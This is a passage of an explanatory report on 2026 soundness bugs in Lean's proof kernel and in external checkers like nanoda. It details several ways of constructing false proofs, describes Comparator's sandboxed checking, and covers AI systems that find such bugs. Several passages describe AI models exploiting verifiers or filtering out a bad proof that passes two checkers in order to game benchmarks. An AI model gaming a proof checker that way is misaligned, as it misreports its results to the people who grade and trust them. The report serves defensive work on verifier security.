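The expression `⟨false⟩` is the member of `W` that contains the value `false`, so `E ⟨false⟩` is well-typed and passes the new check. But `⟨false⟩` is not `w`, and a parameter is supposed to stay the same throughout a definition. In the definition of `List α`, for example, the tail of a list must be another `List α` and cannot be a `List Nat`. The kernel already enforced this rule for ordinary occurrences of a type. It did not enforce it here because `L` stores nothing of the type it takes as its argument, so `E ⟨false⟩` is missing from the auxiliary type, just as `b` was.

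The rule protects induction. The recursor for `E w` proves a property of the members of `E w`, with `w` fixed. If those members could contain members of `E ⟨false⟩`, the induction would have to rely on the property for a type it does not cover.

Adjedj's example does not get that far. The inner `E ⟨false⟩` could lead to a contradiction only if `L` stored a member of it, but then `E ⟨false⟩` would appear in the auxiliary type, where the kernel's older checks would reject it. In the example, `L` stores nothing, and `E w` has exactly one member for every `w`. Nobody is known to have derived a contradiction from this definition, and the Arena lets a checker accept or reject it without penalty.

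The developers closed the gap anyway in pull request #14582, released in version 4.33.1. The kernel now rejects any definition in which the type being defined appears with anything other than its own parameters. According to the Lean Language Reference, such an irregular occurrence could previously go undetected in the phantom argument of a nested type or in an expression that disappears when the kernel computes it. For example, applying a function that always returns `Nat` to `E ⟨false⟩` gives `Nat`, which doesn't contain the irregular `E`.

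This was a sensible change even though it fixed no known contradiction. The argument that Adjedj's example is harmless relies on a different check catching every harmful variant, and the developers had just seen in July that relying on one check to make up for gaps in another can fail. The change causes little inconvenience, since few people would want to write such a definition.

Only some other checkers have followed. In the late November results, 17 checkers rejected Adjedj's example, including Lean's official kernel; 17 accepted it, including nanoda and Carneiro's lean4lean; and two gave no verdict. Lean and its main external checker therefore now differ on whether some definitions are valid, but none of these definitions is known to allow a proof of a false theorem.

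The developers made two more changes to the surrounding code that relate to the same weakness. One makes the kernel reject names containing `_nested`, the word that had puzzled Baskakov. A user-defined type with such a name could clash with the kernel's own auxiliary types. The Lean Language Reference classes this as a soundness bug that does not affect Comparator.

The other goes back to October 2024, when Adjedj complained that the kernel checked inductive types and their constructors but never type checked the recursors it built for them. Breitner replied that such a check should do no harm and not take too much computation. The developers added one in version 4.33.1, in August 2026. It might well have stopped Kumar's exploit had it existed earlier. The recursor for a nested type refers to that type in its original form, so the recursor for `E` would have contained `L (E w) b`, and type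 checking the recursor would have reached the bad projection.

### A mistake in the program, not in the theory

de Moura insists in the postmortem that this was "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". The theory is the set of rules for what counts as a valid proof, and the kernel is a program that is meant to enforce them. The relevant rule here is one of the simplest:

```
If f has type (x : A) → B, and a has type A,
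then f a has type B with a in place of x.
```

In other words, one can apply a function only to an argument of the type it takes. `L` is a function that takes two arguments and returns a type, so the rule applies to `L (E w) b`, with no exception for phantom arguments. A `C` projection applied to a member of `W` has no type under the rules, which makes `L (E w) b`, and therefore the definition of `E`, invalid.

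In July the developers only had to make the kernel follow Lean's existing rules. If those rules had permitted the type `Bad`, every checker that followed them correctly would have accepted a proof of `False`. The developers would then have had to change the rules, which might have broken some legitimate proofs. The repaired kernel still accepts all 150 of the Arena's valid test proofs, which include the whole of Mathlib, and rejects all 97 invalid ones.

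De Moura is therefore right about the bug itself, but mathematicians have not proved the theory sound in this area. Carneiro proved that the theory of an older version of Lean was consistent, given standard set theory with some added axioms about very large sets. He writes that the proof does not apply directly to Lean 4, because nested inductive types and a new rule about when two members of a structure are equal significantly affect the theory. A dissertation by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes.

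Carneiro is now working on a computer-checked account of the theory, along with a proof that a kernel follows it. According to the paper, the treatment of inductive types is incomplete, and finishing it is the largest piece of theoretical work left. In August 2026 de Moura confirmed that the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types. He added that anyone trying to finish verifying that part of the kernel would have found the July bug.

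## Why a second, independent checker accepted the proof too

Nanoda never had the gap that Lean's kernel had, so it accepted Kumar's disproof for a different reason. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in the programming language Rust and announced its first version in *Another Lean type checker* (Chris B, 2019), a forum post that describes the checker as an attempt to learn how Lean works internally.

To use nanoda, users first run a tool that writes a proof and everything it depends on to a text file. Nanoda then uses its own code to check each definition and proof in the file. According to its manual, *nanoda_lib*, users also list the axioms they permit, and by default nanoda stops with an error if the file contains any others. These files are long and tedious to read. In *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), a forum thread, James Hanson mentions that a one-line theorem about adding natural numbers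 comes to 572 lines once exported.

A second checker can catch errors that the first misses, because different programmers tend to make different mistakes. If Lean's developers forget a check, Bailey has probably included it in nanoda, which will then reject a false proof that exploits the omission. In July 2026, nanoda did inspect the argument that Lean skipped, but did not detect what was wrong with it.

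### The error in nanoda

The exploit's bad argument was the mismatched projection, which took a field of `C` from a member of `W`. According to de Moura, the old version of nanoda accepted this expression because it did not check the structure name in a projection.

Neither program was careless about everything. The old Lean kernel rejected mismatched projections wherever it looked for them, and the old nanoda looked inside phantom arguments. A false proof had to contain an error of the kind nanoda missed, in the place where Lean did not look:

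| Faulty expression | Lean before its fix | Nanoda before its fix |
|---|---|---|
| Projection for the wrong structure, in an ordinary place | Rejects | Accepts |
| Text instead of a number, in a phantom argument | Accepts | Rejects |
| Projection for the wrong structure, in a phantom argument | Accepts | Accepts |

Lean's bug made such a combination easier to find. A phantom argument could hold almost any badly typed expression, so an attacker could look for any type error that nanoda missed and build the exploit around it. Lean's release note for version 4.32.2 warns that the "nature of this bug" allows one proof to exploit it together with unrelated bugs in an external checker.

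By 25 July, nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug that Chen reported, so the newest version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as both programs are up to date.

But updating protects people only from reported bugs. Before Chen's report, even the newest nanoda would have accepted the disproof. Many people weren't running a second checker anyway, and in July the instructions for Lean's *Comparator* listed nanoda as optional. Since the incident, the public website that runs Comparator has used nanoda by default, and the Lean FRO follows nanoda's updates daily.

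### Chance and design

Suppose two checkers each miss 1 bad proof in 1,000, at random and independently of each other. Given a million bad proofs, the first checker would accept about 1,000, and the second would reject all but about one of those.

The calculation assumes that the two checkers fail independently. If the second checker is partly a copy of the first and misses half of the bad proofs that the first one misses, the pair lets through 1 bad proof in 2,000, which is only half as many as the first checker would alone.

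It also assumes that the bad proofs are honest mistakes. Someone who has studied both programs can deliberately build a proof that exploits an error in each. The one-in-a-million figure doesn't apply to that person, whose success depends on whether such a proof exists and how long it takes to find.

An AI system can get a bad proof past both checkers without studying their code if it makes enough attempts. If one random bad proof in a million passed both, a system that produced a million would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. Filtering them is easy because checkers give a quick yes or no. A model that has learned to write whatever Lean accepts is therefore a much harder test of a pair of checkers than a class of students.

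### Coincidence, a leaked bug report or stronger models

Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the exploit fitted the bug Chen had just reported, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner suspects that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

The record of Kumar's AI session would probably settle whether the model had seen the report. Developers usually finish collecting a model's training data months before releasing it, so a report this recent could have reached the model only through the internet or files that Kumar supplied. The record should show whether the model opened nanoda's bug reports or downloaded the corrected code. And if a draft from before Chen's report already contained the bad projection, the report cannot have been the projection's source.

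The choice of bug is weak evidence that the model had not seen the fix. The fix would have shown that an up-to-date nanoda would reject the proof, which the model would not have learned from studying only an older copy on Kumar's computer. But if Kumar asked only for a proof that passed the installed copy, rejection by newer versions would not have mattered.

Breitner's suggestion is easier for outsiders to test. They could give the old versions of Lean and nanoda to several AI models without internet access and ask each for a proof of `False` that both programs accept. If models from July 2026 often succeeded and models from a few months earlier never did, that would strongly support the suggestion. It would also help to know whether Chen found the bug with AI.

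Breitner's explanation looks the most plausible so far. Hulin's discovery, described in Lean's release note of 22 July, was AI-assisted, and an AI system from OpenAI found several more kernel bugs within days of Kumar's disproof. The OpenAI work shows what models could do that summer, but it is weak evidence about the timing because it was part of the response to the incident. Breitner's explanation is also compatible with Kumar's, because if models can routinely find these bugs, two people will sometimes find the same one in the same month by coincidence.

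### What the Lean Kernel Arena shows

In January 2026, Breitner opened a discussion of the Lean Kernel Arena, the public test site for proof checkers. By late February, the arena had five separate checkers. Breitner described three of them as serious and complete: Lean's official kernel, nanoda and Carneiro's lean4lean. Each turned out to have a bug that mattered in July. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported the kernel's treatment of inductive types.

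On 25 August 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena listed results for 19 entries on its test of the July exploit:

| Result on the July exploit | Entries |
|---|---|
| Rejected the false proof | 15 |
| Declined to judge it | 1 |
| Crashed | 1 |
| Accepted it | 2 |

Neither acceptance is surprising. One came from version 4.28.0 of the official kernel, which is older than the fix. The other came from parse-only, a program that only reads the file.

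Most checkers, 15 in all, now reject this particular proof. However, their developers had had weeks to respond, so the results do not show how many checkers would have rejected it on the day Kumar published it. Lean4lean, for example, is among the 15, although it had the bug in July.

A recorded rejection does not always mean that a checker found the error, either. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* notes that the site counts every kind of failure by nanoda as a rejection. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, the page for an experimental program based on nanoda's code, credits the program with rejecting a proof of `False`, but it had stopped before reaching the proof, with an error about an expected field missing from the file.

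### How independent the checkers are

Several of the 15 programs that rejected the exploit are closely related. Two are versions of Lean's official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as derived directly from that kernel and "not really an independent implementation". Nanobruijn started as a copy of nanoda, and Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote all the changes, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*. Still-nanoda and sokonanoda also appear from their names to be variants of nanoda. Counting each group of related programs once leaves at most ten independent programs.

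Any variant copied from nanoda before Chen's report would have started with the projection bug, so running it alongside nanoda would not have helped catch Kumar's false disproof.

Programs can also share errors without sharing code. Lean has no complete written specification for programmers to implement. In January, Hanson asked whether it mattered that nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements were not propositions. Breitner agreed that nobody could prove `False` this way, but thought checkers should agree with the official kernel, since they had little else to use as a specification. Bailey added the check within half an hour. Matching the official kernel makes the checkers more consistent, but it also encourages their developers to study that kernel and copy its decisions, including any bad ones.

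By late November the Lean Kernel Arena had 36 entries, written in languages including Haskell, Fortran, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. Nine of them accepted at least one of the site's 97 invalid proofs. Six accepted the same one, a test called `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`, which by its name concerns the recursors of nested types. Two of these six are versions of a single program, metalean, and another two appear to be related, so four apparently separate projects made the same error. That is more likely if some parts of Lean are hard to get right than if errors occur at random, and nested types are an obvious candidate.

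Nanoda and the official kernel both rejected all 97. But these are known attacks, and the developers of both programs have had the chance to fix any bugs the tests exposed.

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post announcing a bet on future false proofs, one of the two authors hopes that the Arena will grow diverse enough that fooling every kernel at once becomes intractable. This seems reasonable, as long as people use many kernels. If the person checking a proof runs only Lean and nanoda, an attacker needs to fool only those two, not all 36 entries.

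### Have external checkers ever caught a kernel error?

Paulson drew a harsher conclusion from the episode in his post of 30 July. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. External checkers need proof terms to recheck, and storing these takes a lot of memory. He compared this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either.

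Running a second checker takes some resources, but fairly modest ones for Lean. Exporting all of Mathlib produces a 5.9-gigabyte file. In the November results, nanoda checked it in 16 minutes of processor time, compared with 34 for the official kernel. Bailey says nanoda is faster because it has only one job, so it can use simpler data structures.

De Moura's postmortem, published two days after Paulson's post, contains several apparent counterexamples. OpenAI's AI system had found other programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

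Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* documents another case. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel must stop people from taking data out of a proof. Otherwise, if one proof contained `true` and another proof of the same proposition contained `false`, taking out their contents would show that `true` equals `false`.

The test defines a type that the faulty kernels treated as a proposition at one point and as ordinary data at another. When they treated it as a proposition, they accepted that two of its members were equal, even though the members contained different values. When they treated it as data, they allowed the proof to extract those values and so derive `False`. Four versions of the official kernel accepted the proof, including 4.33.0, the main release of 10 August, which already contained the fix for Kumar's exploit.

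Nanoda and most of the other checkers rejected this proof. The rejections seem genuine. According to the Arena, the other kernels either reject the strange type or don't allow data to be taken out of it, and both behaviors are correct. If someone had run both Lean and nanoda on this proof in mid-August, only nanoda would have caught the error.

Using both checkers also protects against bugs in nanoda. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* preserves a false proof that Lean's official kernel rejects but nanoda used to accept. An export file includes the rules for computing with each recursor, and a checker should derive these rules itself and compare them with the ones in the file. Nanoda accidentally compared the file's rules with themselves, so they always matched. The test exploits this with a rule for the natural numbers that ignores the induction step. Bailey has since fixed the error.

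The August cases clearly refute Paulson if by "detected" he meant that an external checker rejects a false proof that the kernel accepts. They don't refute him if he meant that an external checker gave the first warning of an unknown bug, because an AI system found the mistakes that de Moura lists, and nanoda's rejections show only that it would have stopped proofs exploiting them.

A June slide deck, Lean (2026), makes the stronger claim that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs "that neither would catch alone". Carneiro comes close to giving an example. By 2024 the lean4lean project had led to finding and fixing one soundness bug, but this came from the effort to verify the checker mathematically rather than from a disagreement over a submitted proof.

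Such disagreements are bound to be rare while nearly everyone who uses Lean is honest. An external checker can give the first warning of a kernel bug only if somebody submits a false proof that exploits it, and mathematicians almost never write such a proof by accident. Kumar's disproof could have provided Paulson's missing example if the people who rechecked it had used a version of nanoda less than a week old.

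## Which false proofs the other safeguards stop

A second checker helps little if a malicious project can interfere with what the checkers receive. Building a Lean project runs its metaprograms, which can do most things any other program can, such as altering files or tampering with the running kernel's memory. They can also redefine notation so that a trivial theorem looks like a famous one. The Lean FRO built Comparator to isolate the final check from such code.

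### When a proof needs Comparator

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs. An honest proof may contain mistakes, but nobody has tried to cheat. A malicious one exploits bugs or misleads the reader, and the guidance puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in this group. De Moura gave a good reason for this in his May lecture, where he said that AI agents that learn by trial and reward "will exploit every shortcut".

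For honest work, the double check marks beside a theorem in the editor are usually enough. They show that the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem. The command `#print axioms` also catches gaps in the earlier theorems that the theorem depends on. lean4checker uses the kernel to recheck every proof in the compiled files, which exposes any theorem that a metaprogram added without a kernel check. For proofs that may be malicious, the guidance recommends Comparator.

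Jason Rute had proposed a similar tool on Lean's forum (Rute, 2025). It would compare a submitted proof with a reference statement and work out the proof's axioms without relying on `#print axioms`, which Rute regarded as part of the user interface and liable to have bugs of its own.

### How Comparator checks a proof

Suppose someone offers a prize for disproving the Collatz conjecture. The organiser writes a challenge file, which defines the Collatz procedure and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof:

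```
theorem collatz_fails : ¬ Collatz := sorry
```

A contestant submits a solution file containing the same theorem with a proof. The organiser also lists the permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones. According to Lean's instructions, Comparator then takes these steps:

1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. Code in the sandbox can read any file but can write only to the project's build folder and the system's device files.
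2. It runs a program called lean4export, also in a sandbox, which writes out the compiled definitions and proofs as text.
3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way. The contestant's metaprograms run during this build.
4. It compares the two exports. Everything that the theorem's statement depends on must be the same in both, so a contestant who has redefined `Collatz` fails here.
5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
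6. It sends the exported solution to Lean's kernel, in a process that has never run the contestant's code.

The text export matters because Lean's compiled files are dangerous to load. They store expressions much as they appear in memory, and Lean follows the memory addresses in them without checking where they lead. A crafted file can therefore give the kernel an object that ordinary Lean code cannot produce. The export contains only a description of each expression, and Comparator builds a new expression from it.

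The organiser must also avoid building the solution outside the sandbox beforehand, because its code could then rewrite the challenge file. The sandbox itself must work, and the instructions include a workaround for a hole in it that Linux 7.1 will close. Lean's kernel must also be correct. If the organiser turns on nanoda as well, only one of the two programs needs to be correct.

Some challenges also need a human judge. An organiser who does not know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true might ask contestants to define a statement called `answer` and prove it equivalent to the hypothesis. The organiser wants `answer` to be `True` or `False`, but Comparator also accepts a submission that defines it as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial.

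The Lean FRO originally developed Comparator for the AIMO competitions, which test AI systems on mathematics. The public benchmark Lean Eval also uses it, and counts a problem as solved if and only if Comparator accepts the solution. An error in Comparator or the kernel could therefore put a cheating model at the top of a leaderboard.

### Four ways to fake a proof

In 2026 people published several false proofs that got past at least one of Lean's safeguards. The proofs exploited quite different faults, and Comparator stopped most of them.

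*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted on 4 January, gives a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long. The proof takes the negative number −4,294,967,296 and makes Lean treat the object in memory as a natural number. The kernel's fast built-in routines for natural numbers mishandled this malformed number, which let Lean prove both that it was not greater than 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 and that it was not less than or equal to it. Every natural number must be one or the other, so this is a contradiction.

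The proof's only axiom was a standard one. It passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, another tool for judging untrusted proofs, because both read compiled files, which preserve the malformed object. In Comparator's text export, the object becomes the ordinary number 4,294,967,296 and the proof fails.

SafeVerify's developer released a fix within six hours. Henrik Böving, who helped to build Comparator, replied that the numbers were not the real problem. He said that somebody could almost certainly do the same thing with bad memory addresses, and that the only consistent defence was not to load compiled files at all. This seems right, since an attacker blocked by a filter for one kind of malformed object could invent another.

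**A leftover assumption**

The bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, issue #14484, was in the kernel's handling of temporary variables. To check a function that takes a proof of P, the kernel creates a variable that stands for an arbitrary proof of P. This variable is an assumption, so it must not be used outside the function.

NVD's *CVE-2026-72711 Detail* describes how a metaprogram could get the kernel to accept a false proof. The metaprogram had the kernel create a temporary variable standing for an assumed proof of `False` and save the variable's type in a cache. It then withdrew the assumption, but the saved type remained. Finally, it submitted an opaque definition (one whose contents Lean hides from later proofs) that contained only that variable. The kernel rejected leftover variables in theorems and ordinary definitions but did not check for them in opaque definitions, so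 it used the saved type and accepted the definition as a proof of `False`.

Comparator is unaffected because the trick works only from inside the kernel's own process, which the contestant's code cannot reach.

Sources differ on which release fixed the bug. Lean's release note gives 4.32.1. NVD gives 4.32.2, and OSV's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, lists 4.32.1 as still vulnerable. Both entries come from VulnCheck's record, so they count as one source. Lean's note is more likely to be right, because the developers issued 4.32.1 specifically to fix this bug and the note identifies the change that fixed it. Version 4.32.2 is safe from this bug on either account and also fixes #14576.

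The security company Trail of Bits was experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review when it found an error in a function that extracts part of a text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports that the function gave two different results for a single byte at an extremely distant position. Its definition in Lean's logic gave an empty text, while the compiled version, which runs faster, returned the entire original text.

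This bug made false proofs possible because Lean lets users settle a slow calculation by running compiled code and accepting the result as an axiom, a feature called native evaluation. Users could therefore prove that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty. From that contradiction they could derive Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor displayed its usual check marks.

The kernel had accepted the compiled result only as an axiom, so it was not at fault. `#print axioms` listed this axiom alongside the three standard ones, and Comparator rejects the proof unless the organiser has permitted it. The error affected stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report, and five days after the report they made the definition and the compiled code agree.

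Kumar's disproof of Collatz used a metaprogram to send the kernel a nested inductive type with a badly typed phantom argument. Once this definition existed, the exploit no longer needed any running code. The export preserved the bad definition, Comparator rebuilt it, and the kernel again failed to check the argument.

The exploit's hash collision also survived export, because Kumar's project padded its expressions until their real hashes collided. Lean computes new hashes when it rebuilds exported expressions, so the hashes collided again. In January Böving had guessed that someone could build an expression labelled with a false hash, but exporting it would have removed the false label.

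| False proof | What it exploited | Does `#print axioms` expose it? | Does Comparator stop it using only Lean's kernel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's malformed number | An impossible object in memory | No | Yes |
| Hulin's leftover assumption (#14484) | The kernel's cache, from inside its process | No | Yes |
| Trail of Bits' string function | Compiled code that disagreed with its definition | Yes | Yes, with only the standard axioms permitted |
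| Kumar's Collatz disproof (#14576) | A missing check in the kernel | No | No |

In January, Böving described Comparator as a judge that nobody could trick without finding a real bug in the kernel. Kumar's project relied on such a bug, so it is not evidence that Comparator's design failed.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* lists six confirmed or possible soundness bugs that the developers fixed over the summer, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Of the six, only #14576 and an error in how the kernel handles levels affect users of Comparator. Lean uses levels to separate propositions from ordinary data types and to prevent paradoxes. The notes recommend nanoda as protection against bugs that get past Comparator.

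According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1*, nanoda accepted the original false proof for the August bug that confused propositions with ordinary data, although it rejects the Lean Kernel Arena's test for that bug. Someone who ran both programs in mid-August could therefore have been fooled. The developers believe that lean4lean did not have this bug.

Lean's guidance has changed accordingly. The Lean Language Reference used to name Comparator alone as the gold standard. The current version adds external checkers and recommends running Comparator on malicious proofs with the option `--paranoid`, which checks the proof with several kernels. Lean now ships with five kernels, including nanoda and lean4lean. In July, users had to install nanoda separately and turn it on.

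### Would restricting metaprograms help?

Kumar, Hulin and Hanson all used metaprograms to send the kernel something that ordinary source text could not express. That explains the proposal to remove or at least restrict metaprogramming in Lean. That change would not have prevented exploitation of the string error, which required only a normal Lean feature.

De Moura replied that the kernel must reject badly typed declarations "on its own, in its own process", regardless of who sends them. In the discussion of Hanson's proof, Aaron Liu said that a tactic can safely use any function, even an unsafe one, provided that no bad function ends up in the proof term.

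A limited restriction might still catch some cheats. According to SafeVerify's developer, some services built on that tool already reject source files that use a Lean attribute that tells the compiler to replace a function with different code. A competition could also refuse any submission that sends definitions directly to the kernel. This would probably have stopped Kumar's project as published, but it would also reject some honest projects with unusual tactics.

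But a filter of this kind fails if it misses even one route to the kernel that an attacker can use. De Moura therefore has a much stronger case about where correctness must come from than against adding filters. After July the developers had to repair the kernel whether or not anyone filtered submissions.

### Should a soundness bug count as a security vulnerability?

In an advisory of 2 August, Brossard treated #14576 as a security flaw and asked for a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of such flaws. The bug received the number CVE-2026-72844 on 20 August.

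People rate its severity differently. CVSS, the usual scoring system, runs from 0 to 10, and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high.

| Source | CVSS version | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brossard | 3.1 | 7.1 | High |
| CERT CVE | 3.1 | 6.3 | Medium |
| VulnCheck | 4.0 | 6.8 | Medium |

Brossard's score appears to be an arithmetic mistake. CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), a Croatian entry for the bug, uses the same ratings as Brossard for how hard the attack is and what damage it does. These give 4.0 for impact and 1.8 for ease of exploitation. The formula adds the two numbers and, where the harm spreads to other systems, multiplies the total by 1.08. The result is 6.3, which is medium severity.

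The difference between 6.3 and 6.8 is less informative than the difference in the underlying ratings, because the two versions of CVSS use different formulas. Brossard counts harm to other systems that rely on Lean's proofs, whereas VulnCheck assumes no harm outside Lean. Without the spread to other systems, Brossard's ratings give only 5.5. NVD publishes VulnCheck's score, and had not added one from its parent agency, NIST, when it last updated the entry in August.

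Brossard is concerned with formal proofs used as evidence that software is safe. The strictest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires a mathematical proof that a product matches its specification. Standards for aircraft and car software can also involve formal proofs. Brossard does not name a certified product that relies on Lean, and argues only that the bug would undermine any such evidence produced with Lean.

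The advisory and the CVE entry both give a malicious dependency as an example. Suppose a company uses Lean to prove that its software never reveals a password, and imports a library of tactics from a stranger. An update to the library could add a tactic that secretly uses a proof of `False`. The tactic would "prove" that the software was safe even if it was not, and `#print axioms` would show nothing unusual.

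The company's bigger problem, however, is that building the library lets the stranger run code on its computers. Vlad Tsyrklevich raised this in January, in the discussion of Hanson's proof. Tsyrklevich could see why AI companies might worry about a model gaming Lean, but asked why anyone else should care. Tsyrklevich thought a more serious danger for ordinary users was that reading a proof interactively runs its author's code, which could take over the reader's machine.

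This objection is a good reason not to treat every soundness bug as an emergency. An attacker who can already run code beside the kernel gains little from another way to trick it, as Lean's developers said of #14484. But the objection is weaker for #14576, because even if a careful company built the library in a sandbox and rechecked the exported proofs on a clean computer, the kernel there would still accept the false proof. People who judge competitions, bounties or AI benchmarks take the same precautions, so they had the most to lose from this bug. The bounties at stake were small, though. Hanson warned one site, TheoremMarketplace, about the malformed number, but it was paying in play money because its creator wasn't confident that it was secure.

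VulnCheck gives both #14484 and #14576 a CVSS score of 6.8, although only #14576 defeats Comparator. NVD lists the same score for a soundness bug in Rocq, another proof assistant. An organisation that decides what to fix first by CVSS score would give all three bugs the same priority.

Automated security pages can be misleading in other ways. TridentStack's *CVE-2026-72844*, a software vendor's page with data from 21 August, reports no published fix, although Lean 4.32.2 is dated more than three weeks earlier. It also estimates a 0.18% chance that anyone will exploit the bug within 30 days, which is little help to someone who has just received a suspicious proof.

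Still, a CVE number gets the attention of people who don't read Lean's forum. On 24 August Vasilev (2026) opened a ticket for a Rocq vulnerability in Fedora, a version of Linux, and Fedora closed it on 6 October after updating its Rocq package. Security teams already have routines for finding and replacing old software, and these work for proof assistants too. A private reporting channel would also give developers a chance to fix a bug before an exploit appeared, which did not happen with Kumar's.

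Soundness bugs are in one respect easier to deal with than most vulnerabilities, because a company can run an old proof through a repaired kernel to find out whether the proof depended on the bug. Updating software cannot recover a stolen password. Brossard recommends rechecking proofs this way for security-critical work. Rechecking won't undo decisions people have already made based on a false proof, but it means they need not discard all their earlier proofs.

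The best policy is probably to treat a soundness bug as a security vulnerability if a false proof that exploits it can pass Comparator, and otherwise as a serious but ordinary bug. Lean's developers already come close to this policy, as they usually state in their release notes whether a soundness bug affects Comparator's users. This information is more useful than a CVSS score to someone deciding whether to recheck a proof.

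## AI systems as finders of kernel bugs

Nobody outside Kumar's project knows whether it began as a search for a kernel bug. Other people have used AI systems to look for errors in proof checkers and have found many.

In March 2026, four months before the Collatz disproof, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with expert hints, to look for proofs of `False` in proof checkers. The model found seven in Rocq and others in nanoda and lean4lean, but none in Lean's official kernel.

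The counts in these results are poor evidence for ranking Lean's kernel above the others. A model finds more bugs where it has better hints, and Rocq's developers publish a list of past critical bugs, which is a good guide to where others may be. Seven proofs of `False` also need not mean seven bugs, because an attacker can often exploit one error in several ways. There is still some reason to expect Rocq to do worse than Lean. Carneiro attributes Rocq's periodic soundness bugs to the many interacting features in its kernel, and Lean's designers chose simpler foundations partly to avoid this problem.

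Stérin's model found no bugs in Lean's official kernel, but that is very little evidence that the kernel had none. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, Lean 4.28.0, a version from early 2026, accepts false proofs based on errors that nobody reported until August. It also accepts the test based on Kumar's exploit. These bugs were presumably already in the kernel when the model searched it.

### OpenAI's first search of the kernel

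After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean FRO search the kernel for bugs with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. Selsam had written an external checker for an earlier version of Lean in 2017. By 1 August, four days after Gopinathan's bug report, the search had led to six fixes, according to de Moura. An attacker could reach the errors they fixed only through a metaprogram, and nanoda caught them all.

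Only some programming mistakes in a kernel let someone prove `False`. When the fixes reached users in version 4.33.0, the Lean Language Reference classed three of the six errors as soundness bugs and one as a possible soundness bug. The table also includes three errors that Selsam reported later in August.

| Fix | What was wrong | Soundness bug? | Did nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| #14607 | Too few checks for leftover temporary variables | Possibly | Yes |
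| #14608 | Inconsistent levels in some recursive definitions | Not known to be | Yes |
| #14609 | An error in the module system | Yes | Yes |
| #14613 | Propositions with disguised levels | Yes | Yes |
| #14615 | Too little simplification of levels in inductive types | No | Yes |
| #14616 | User-defined names that clash with auxiliary types | Yes | Yes |
| #14806 | Comparisons that depended on earlier comparisons | Yes | Yes |
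| #14807 | Confusion about which types are propositions | Yes | No |
| #14838 | A memory counter that could overflow | Yes | Not affected |

Of the first six, only #14613, the error in how the kernel handles levels, affected people who used Comparator without an external checker. A proposition has level 0, and an ordinary type such as `Nat` has level 1. A level can also be a formula such as `imax a b`, which equals 0 if `b` is 0 and the larger of `a` and `b` otherwise. So `imax 1 0` equals 0, and a type with that level is a proposition.

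The kernel did not detect some formulas that can equal 0, so it could treat a proposition as ordinary data. Someone could then extract different values from two proofs that count as equal.

### A type that is only sometimes a proposition

Selsam kept looking, now with OpenAI's internal models, and reported three more ways to prove `False`. The developers fixed them in version 4.33.1 on 21 August. One relied on the flaw in how the kernel saved its comparisons. An OpenAI agent then produced two distinct exploits for that flaw. Nanoda and Breitner's new checker, lean-inductive-models, rejected both exploits.

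The bug behind #14807 again concerned the difference between propositions and data. The kernel function `is_prop` checks whether a type is a proposition by computing the type's own type and testing whether the result is `Prop`, Lean's name for the type of all propositions. When this calculation got stuck, the old version of the function returned false, although it should have rejected the expression as malformed.

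To exploit this, an attacker needs a type that the kernel first accepts as a proposition and later fails to recognise as one. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* contains such a type. Simplified, the trick works like this:

1. The attacker defines three truth values, `a`, `b` and `c`. The kernel can see that `a` equals `b` and that `b` equals `c`, but its comparison procedure fails to see that `a` equals `c`.
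2. Let P be the statement `a = b` and Q the statement `a = c`. The kernel treats P and Q as the same statement, because `b` and `c` match. It therefore accepts a proof of Q wherever it expects a proof of P.
3. The attacker defines a type `Owner` that depends on a proof of P and holds a truth value. Working out whether `Owner` is a proposition involves a calculation with that proof. For an arbitrary proof of P the answer is `Prop`, so the kernel accepts `Owner` as a proposition.
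4. The attacker supplies a proof of Q. The calculation now has to match `a` with `c` and gets stuck. The function `is_prop` answers "no", and the kernel lets the attacker take out the truth value.

Two members of `Owner` count as equal even when one holds `true` and the other holds `false`, so extracting their contents leads to a proof of `False`.

The fix makes the kernel reject a type if the calculation gets stuck. The developers also had to repair an old copy of the same check in another file. Someone had already noted in a comment there that the code should use `is_prop`, but nobody had made the change.

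Selsam also used OpenAI's models to generate a variant, which Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* preserves. The variant uses the type's recursor, rather than a projection, to recover what a proof contains, which in this case is itself a type. The kernel then treats an empty type and a type with a member as the same, which gives the empty type a member. A kernel that only blocked projections out of propositions would still be vulnerable to this attack.

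### Did the external checkers catch it?

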